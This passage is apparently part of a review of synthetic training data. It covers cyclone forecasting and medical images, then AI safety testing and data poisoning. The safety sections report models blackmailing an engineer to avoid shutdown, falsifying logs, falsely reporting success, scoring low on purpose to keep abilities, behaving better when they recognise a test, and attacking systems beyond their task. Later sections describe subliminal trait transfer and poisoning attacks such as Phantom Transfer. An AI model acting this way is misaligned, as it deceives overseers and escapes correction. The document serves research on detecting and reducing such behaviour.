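Modern systems are also still better at predicting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will become. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds more. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, and FGN's winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on a more accurate source.

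Better real records can help with this. WeatherNext Cyclones, a forecasting model that has run live since June 2025, was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models such as the American system HAFS.

### Would simulated storms help?

Sun and colleagues proposed, but did not try, adding strong cyclones from a physics simulator to the training data to cover storms beyond any on record. They considered this more promising than using an AI generator, because nobody had shown that such generators could produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. The developer would also have to fit each storm into plausible weather for the rest of the globe.

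Researchers can now simulate suitable storms in several ways. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using their catalogues of simulated extremes as training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and search for small changes to the initial weather that would have made it far more dangerous. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but with such changes the simulated Fiona followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes an AI system trained to imitate a detailed storm simulator. The system needs less than a three-hundredth of the simulator's computation.

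It remains unproven whether a forecasting model trained on such storms would predict a real one stronger than any in its records. Researchers could test this by repeating the cyclone experiment with simulated Category 5 cyclones added to the training data that lacked strong ones, then testing the retrained model on the same 20 real storms.

Mixing simulated and real records is easier for narrower tasks. *Deep Learning Imputation of Missing Radius of Maximum Winds (Rmax) Values* (2026) describes a method for filling gaps in storm records by training a model first on simulated cyclones and then on real ones. One of its simulated datasets extends 38 years of history to 10,000 years by statistical resampling. The resampling produces many new combinations of track and strength, but the frequency of the strongest storms still depends on those 38 years.

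### Errors that come from the simulator

An AI model trained on a simulator's output can learn the simulator's mistakes along with its physics. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, measured this with AI models that imitate the climate. Two of them had the same design, but one was trained on output from a physics simulator called SHiELD and the other on ERA5, which also served as the record of real weather. Zhang compared each model with its training source and with ERA5 to separate errors inherited from the source from those the model introduced.

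SHiELD produced between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. The model trained on SHiELD had the same excess, while the model trained on ERA5 produced roughly the right number. Most of the error came from SHiELD's average climate, which was too warm in hot regions. A developer could check for this kind of bias before generating any training data. Importance sampling would not remove the bias, since even perfect weights would only reproduce SHiELD's own rates with less computation.

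The student models also introduced an error of their own because they do not track soil moisture. Wet soil cools the air for weeks, and dry soil warms it. In the student models, the correlation between one summer day's land temperature and later days' fell to nearly zero within 8 days, compared with 11 days in ERA5 and 12 in SHiELD. A model can therefore produce the right number of hot days and still be unreliable for a long drought, in which dry soil and heat reinforce each other.

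### Generated images in medicine

Medicine rarely has a simulator that can use known laws to work out what a rare disease looks like. Developers can instead train an image generator on real scans or photographs, use it to produce more examples of the rare condition, and add these to the training data of a diagnostic model. The generator might show a rare skin cancer on skin tones or under lighting that appeared in its training data only with common conditions. But if the few real photographs of the cancer all include a ruler, the generator may add rulers too, and the diagnostic model may learn to treat a ruler as a sign of the disease. The generator may also leave out an unusual form of the disease that was missing from its training data.

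Developers can only tell whether the extra images help by testing the model on photographs of real patients. Suppose a hospital has photographs of 40 patients with the rare cancer. A developer uses those of 20 patients to train the generator and the diagnostic model, and keeps the rest for testing. All photographs of one patient must stay on the same side of the split, or the model may simply recognise the person's skin. If the generated images raise the number of cancers found from 12 to 15 out of 20, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Photographs of patients from another hospital, taken with different cameras, would be a harder test.

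False alarms matter as well. If the cancer affects one person in 10,000, about ten of every 100,000 people screened would have it. Finding 75% of them instead of 60% would catch one or two more. But if the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 2%, about 1,000 more people would receive a false alarm.

The model's probabilities need the same kind of weighting as the simulated crashes. If the cancer makes up 10% of the training images and the model gives a patient a 50% chance of having it, correcting for the cancer's real frequency lowers that to about 0.09%. This assumes that the generated images look like real cases. A developer can test this assumption by comparing the model's results on new generated images with its results on the held-back patients. If the model finds 95% of the generated cancers and 75% of the real ones, the sim-to-real gap is 20 percentage points.

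## Generated situations for safety training and testing

Safety researchers invent situations in which an AI system could seriously misbehave, and use them both to train models and to test them. A developer can check a diagnostic model against real patients, because people fall ill whether or not anyone is testing a model. But to learn from real cases whether a model would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, a developer would have to give it the chance and wait, and even one case could do unacceptable harm.

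In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in simulations. It had not seen this in real use, so at first there were no real cases to learn from. In one simulation, a model handling a company's email finds messages showing that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or accept being wiped.

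Developers now take some cases from real incidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI later built a test from similar problems. But an incident shows only one way a model can go wrong, and developers want to prevent the others before they happen.

### Dilemmas with reasoned answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct the blackmail. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than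 Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers first trained the model on situations like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of "honeypot" scenarios, which tempted an AI by giving it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A judge model then selected transcripts in which the AI resisted. For a second version, the researchers gave the generator extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and admit uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training, much as OpenAI deleted the policy text in deliberative alignment. The new answers were more likely to explain why the unethical action would be wrong, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored it.

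In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision, and asks what to do.

| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, AI resists and gives reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
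| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The percentages are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All the honeypot data showed the AI resisting, so most of the improvement came from the reasons, which the model explained in its answers because the researchers had turned off its separate reasoning trace.

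To make the advice data, Claude drafted a request based on one part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. One request was for help settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude then improved the request, answered it, and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that final rewrite, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. Skipping the step that improved the request made no clear difference.

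Training on the advice data also gives better evidence that the model learned something general, because a conversation about a user's problem looks nothing like a test in which an agent reads email and acts. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on generated honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

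Apollo Research and OpenAI also combined written principles with generated cases in their 2025 work, described earlier, which sharply reduced covert rule-breaking by o3. A later OpenAI post describes some of the tests. In one, a model has recorded values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. In another, it has to make an impossible fix to a program, and the test is whether it falsely reports success. In a third, it learns that its developers will remove some of its abilities if it scores high on a set of questions.

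### Documents about how AI systems behave

If models pick up bad expectations about AI from their pretraining text, developers could try to change the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

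The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other models generated about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour in similar situations and about as many showing bad behaviour. The documents were written as news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

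| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas filtered text hardly ever shows an AI facing such a choice. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training also worked. After post-training, models trained this way made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on the examples throughout pretraining.

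The evidence of harm from bad examples is weaker. Random choices would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% on the article questions may partly reflect a small model's limited ability to answer them. On the textbook questions, the bad examples had no effect. After post-training, the model trained with them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

Chance cannot explain the fall to 6% on the textbook questions. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and on overlapping subjects, so this is a modest test of generalisation. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The good documents lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples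 starts to behave badly in general.

Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar method on larger models. They generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, then trained a base model on them before teaching it to chat. A large, carefully made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many portrayed ordinary difficult conversations and described how the character set boundaries or stayed calm. The researchers do not know whether those psychological details matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well.

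The model also recalled the constitution less accurately when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers. They suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents, and learn from chat how an assistant uses those facts. A chat in which the assistant gives unfamiliar facts about itself might teach the model that assistants make things up.

The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the experiment used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful and left out the much larger amount of training on coding and other skills. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think?", so they had not fully adopted the character that the documents described.

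### Generating the tests

Researchers used to write most safety tests by hand, which is slow, and a published test can end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses a model to generate each test as it runs. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting to whatever the tested model does, and a judge model scores the transcript. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran each of 181 seeds with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges scored each transcript. The new seeds include situations where agents collude or where professional duties conflict with ethics.

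Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while a related tool measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It invents detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An agent runs the scenarios, simulating the user and any tools.
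4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The researchers used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. To check the tool, they used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten unusual habits. Bloom told nine of the altered models apart from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed just as often. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

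The results depend on which model runs the scenarios. For one planted habit, the gap between the altered and original models was about six points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the test, and only one point when GPT-5 did. A low score can therefore mean that the model running the test failed to bring out the behaviour.

Even an accurate score is hard to convert into an estimate of real-world risk. The driving simulations in the previous section used weights to correct for how often each situation occurs on real roads, but nobody knows how often a real company would give a model emails like Kyle's and a reason to use them. Petri's scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing models.

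OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gets closer to real frequencies by starting from 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model continue from there, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A case counted as serious if a reasonable user would strongly object, for instance because the agent had deleted stored data without asking.

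That is about one serious case per 1,600 tasks, so a 1,000-task test would find none about half the time. The method can measure rare misbehaviour in ordinary work, but it cannot show how a model would behave in a kind of situation that no employee has yet created.

### How often models recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a real situation, which is doubtful if it can tell that it is being tested. In Anthropic's original blackmail study, the model misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real. Recent system cards report how often newer models recognise a test.

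| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning traces that showed awareness of a test, in simulated Codex tasks | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, in Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice, in automated audits | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35% |

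Astra's share in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, both because of this result and because it had only three days for testing.

The figures for Claude are not comparable with OpenAI's because they come from a different kind of measurement. An investigator model examines the tested model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge decides whether awareness of the test affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that the card gives little idea of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

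A simple calculation shows why the effect matters more than the frequency. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises. If it misbehaves at a rate a in those and b in the others, the test shows

m = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so a is zero. Then b = m / (1 − r). If the model recognises half the cases, its real rate of misbehaviour is about twice what the test shows. If it recognises 95% of them, the real rate is 20 times what the test shows. Counting only the cases where a model mentions the test in its reasoning trace could therefore be badly misleading, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being tested.

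In simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra had 57% fewer. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain Astra's advantage on these tasks.

Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by intervening on its internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the activity associated with recognising a test. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but most other results changed little.

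A newer model reacted more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result covers only one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. It is still relevant to the 43% in the table because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

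### Where the habit comes from

Models can learn to recognise safety tests without being trained on them. OpenAI examined versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that taught it general skills, before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of safety tests in which the model identified what was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about how tasks are scored and monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Metagaming increased even on tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

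A model with this habit could pass through safety training by working out what the grader wants. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of the skills training with the version it released:

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Scoring low to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row comes from the model learning to be honest for good reasons or learning to stop writing about the grader. In the second row, metagaming and misbehaviour both increased, so a model that thinks about its grader does not always behave better. It may also misjudge what the grader wants.

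### Making tests more realistic

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clues that a situation is a test. Some come from the task itself. For example, a scenario about secret information has to give the model secret information, even if that looks suspicious. Others are mistakes in the simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool outputs that contradict each other.

For Petri 2.0, the company tried to remove the second kind. It rewrote the seeds with more concrete background, so that the auditor had less to invent, and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced recognition by a median of 47.3%. This reduction is relative, so a model that had recognised 40% of tests would now recognise about 21%. The new seeds alone reduced recognition by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

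Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which suggests that the clues had not been suppressing much misbehaviour. But several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunities, which now came later and among mundane material. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look safer because the model did not notice an opportunity to misbehave.

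Borrowing real material can also improve realism. An add-on for the third version of Petri, which Anthropic has handed over to the non-profit Meridian Labs, runs tests with the instructions and software that a model has in actual use. OpenAI checked its simulated Codex tasks by showing a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

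### Do models learn principles or the look of a test?

The advice data is some evidence that principles transfer, because it changed how an agent acted although it contained only conversations. A model that had only memorised what honeypots look like would not have benefited from it. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They took chat tasks in which users made harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were never needed. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests, even though it had not practised acting as an agent.

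OpenAI reports tests of Astra in situations outside its training. In one test, built after the training was complete, the model meets a barrier during a work task, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI developed another test after the Hugging Face break-in and built no training tasks specifically to target it. The models faced extremely hard security problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI says it taught Astra its written principles through a large and varied set of examples, but it does not say how many of these a model generated, so the results cannot be credited to synthetic data in particular.

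The opposing argument is that training and test scenarios are too similar. Models write both, often from the same family, and the earlier findings that their answers are alike suggest that the scenarios may share a style. Rewarding good behaviour in these scenarios could teach a model to behave well whenever it notices that style. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record fits this view, since its training removed the blackmail but much less of the other misbehaviour.

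New kinds of scenarios also keep exposing failures. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces in a 2026 follow-up and found agents altering records and hiding a change to a program. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The reason was recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not a generated test.

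A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) most directly challenges Astra's perfect score. AISI also gave the model difficult security problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the task and attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra seems to have followed a stated limit much more reliably than one it had to infer, and a general principle should help a model infer limits.

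Astra often considered in its reasoning that the AISI environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. According to AISI, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their task.

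## Errors and hidden traits that pass from generator to student

Even a varied set of generated examples can teach a student things its developer did not intend. The student learns a false statement as readily as a true one if both are fluent. It can also pick up a generator's habits, sometimes from data that shows no trace of them.

### False statements

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained only on generated text. It scored 12.1 points higher on a coding test than an earlier Phi-3 model trained on both generated text and ordinary web pages, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Models trained only on generated text also made up more facts. Microsoft trained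 Phi-4 itself on 40% newly generated text and 15% rewritten web pages, with the rest made up of ordinary web pages, code, and sources such as books and papers.

Tests of bootstrapped pretraining showed that generated documents also contain more false statements than real documents do. Yang and colleagues found errors in 15.1% of generated documents in a shorter run, but in only 8.7% when the generator had learned from more text.

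Developers filter out such errors in several ways, but each method misses some. For Phi-4, Microsoft had a model answer each collected question several times and treated the most common answer as correct. This removes occasional slips but, as with R-Zero, keeps a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. Microsoft also had models criticise and revise their own drafts, but a model is likely to miss an error that comes from its own parameters. Running generated code exposes programs that fail but does not check the explanations around them.

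A developer can check rewritten text by comparing it with its source. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained their generators with a reward for staying faithful to the original. For rewrites that changed the format, a small judge model classified each output as faithful or unfaithful. Its labels matched those from one of Google's Gemini models 95% of the time, so it can miss some errors. The comparison also cannot reveal errors in the source itself, and Abdin and colleagues found that even minor ones could badly damage the documents generated from it. An invented textbook chapter can't be checked this way because it has no source.

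### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Like STaR, any method that checks only final answers accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives the example of Jo, who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. A model calculated that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in that hour. It then divided the remaining 120 pages by 30, dropping the minus sign without explanation, and got the correct answer of four hours to finish the book.

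Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such flaws in a small model's solutions into six types. The most common was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another was using an invalid method that happens to give the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after working that does not lead to it. The model had probably memorised many of these results in pretraining. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

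Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. The researchers chose 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved that way. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers to these problems, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini gave 25 correct answers, 12 of them through flawed reasoning.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues used a grader model that scores the whole solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Training with this grader cut miracle steps by 71%. It also raised, from 26.7% to 62.6%, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. The grader may still miss flaws that the marking scheme does not anticipate.

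Rejecting every flawed solution can also slow a model's early improvement. According to *FAPO* (2025), 20% to 40% of the attempts in which various models reached the correct answer contained flawed reasoning. These attempts helped a model improve early in training but limited its improvement later.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Models can also pass on habits of style, which a check for accuracy would not catch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality.

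OpenAI says a model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins can grow when developers reuse its answers as training data, and it found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It does not report how much of the spread came from this data and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

A reviewer would have had no reason to reject a single answer that mentioned a goblin. OpenAI could filter out the telltale words once it knew what to look for, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Some traits leave no telltale words in the data to filter out.

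### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently:

1. They instructed a generator to love a particular animal.
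2. With that instruction in place, the generator continued sequences of numbers, producing 30,000 responses.
3. A filter removed every response that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they asked a control student, trained on numbers from a copy that had received no instruction.

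The students named several of the animals more often than the controls did. The effect was stronger for politicians. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a generator told to favour him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Google's Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none.

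### Why a shared starting model matters

The original explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, is that the generator and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose the generator's trait comes from a small change Δ to those parameters. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the student's parameters by

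δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the generator's own change is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative for any input. Training on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the generator, which can pass on the preference. The formula does not predict how strong the preference will be. If the student starts from different parameters, the same change Δ would have a different effect in its network, and the argument no longer holds.

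*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the generator's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on numbers the generator then produces learns a similar shift. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. The mechanism also helps explain why some traits do not transfer. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer to the student, and adding the corresponding shift directly to the model did not produce them either.

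### How far the effect extends

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system message. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was given the same message as in training, but in only 12.9% without a message, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

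Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all 160 million parameters of a small model. They also tested whether the generator and student need a common starting point, using two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how often a student trained on number sequences favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in those successful runs.

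| Generator and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

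The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but is much stronger with one. Even the smaller gains may overstate the risk in ordinary training, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

In another form of distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. Using different models as teacher and student did not consistently prevent traits from passing this way, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 such pairs. The student can learn from the probability the teacher gives to "bear" even if the word never appears in the text.

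Subliminal learning can transmit skills and conditional behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the generator's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A second generator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

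In a third experiment, a model played chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating. After training on numbers from a model that always tried to cheat, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before. In the French and chess experiments, the student also learned from the generator's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

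### Deliberately corrupted data

An attacker could corrupt a generator to try to influence the students that learn from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that comments planted in public discussions can shift what a pretrained model favours. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models tested, though these had only about a billion parameters.

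A corrupted generator can still produce mostly clean data. In the datasets that *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) examines, fewer than 0.25% of the prompts used to generate data touched on the corrupted subject, so nearly all the output was clean. However, the paper warns that attackers can design corruption to spread through synthetic data.

Bad examples that do reach a student can have a large effect. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes one set of tests on unfamiliar tasks in which a planted bias appeared 6 to 29 times more often in the student than in its teacher. Common filters did not reliably stop the bias. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues adapted subliminal learning into an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The attack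 worked whichever model had produced the data, so they recommend auditing the trained model too.

### Checking a dataset as a whole

A reviewer who reads examples one at a time can miss a trait that is spread thinly across all of them. Suppose a hidden preference makes a generator write the number 347 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. A single 347 is almost no evidence of the preference, but 100,000 numbers would contain about 1,100 of them instead of 1,000, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The developer would need clean data from the same generator for comparison to notice the difference.

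Actual number sequences are also hard to judge individually. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving generator's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one random sequence of each kind, it ranked the two correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If that small advantage is real, averaging over thousands of sequences would make it clear.

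Number frequencies may not fully explain the transfer, though. Tang and colleagues replaced a generator's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These reproduced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so much of the signal in OLMo came from something other than frequency.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) propose a more thorough test, SALVE, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. It searches for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset. In theory, this is the instruction that was actually used. SALVE first trains a set of vectors to stand in for the instruction, then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

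SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from generators told to love one of four animals. It also recovered traits from datasets that had failed to pass them on to a student. This is good evidence that SALVE can detect simple traits that come from a written instruction. A trait the generator learned through training, like the French habit, would be a harder test.

### Records, different generators and tests of the student

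A developer can record which model produced each example, with what instructions and from what source. If a generator later turns out to be faulty, the developer can find and remove its output. Support for keeping such records comes more from this practical benefit than from experiments, and the records cannot reveal a fault that nobody has discovered.

Researchers can sometimes work out where data came from when records are missing. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces a distilled model's output back to the models it learned from. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares model "fingerprints" to suggest which models are related, but further tests must confirm the link. These methods could help a developer who wants a generator unrelated to the student, because models from different companies may have learned from the same generators.

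Experiments support using a generator from a different model family than the student's to weaken subliminal learning from number sequences. The evidence that this helps is much weaker when the student trains on a teacher's probabilities, or against a deliberate attack like Phantom Transfer. A generator from another family can also make its own factual errors, and may share some errors with the student.

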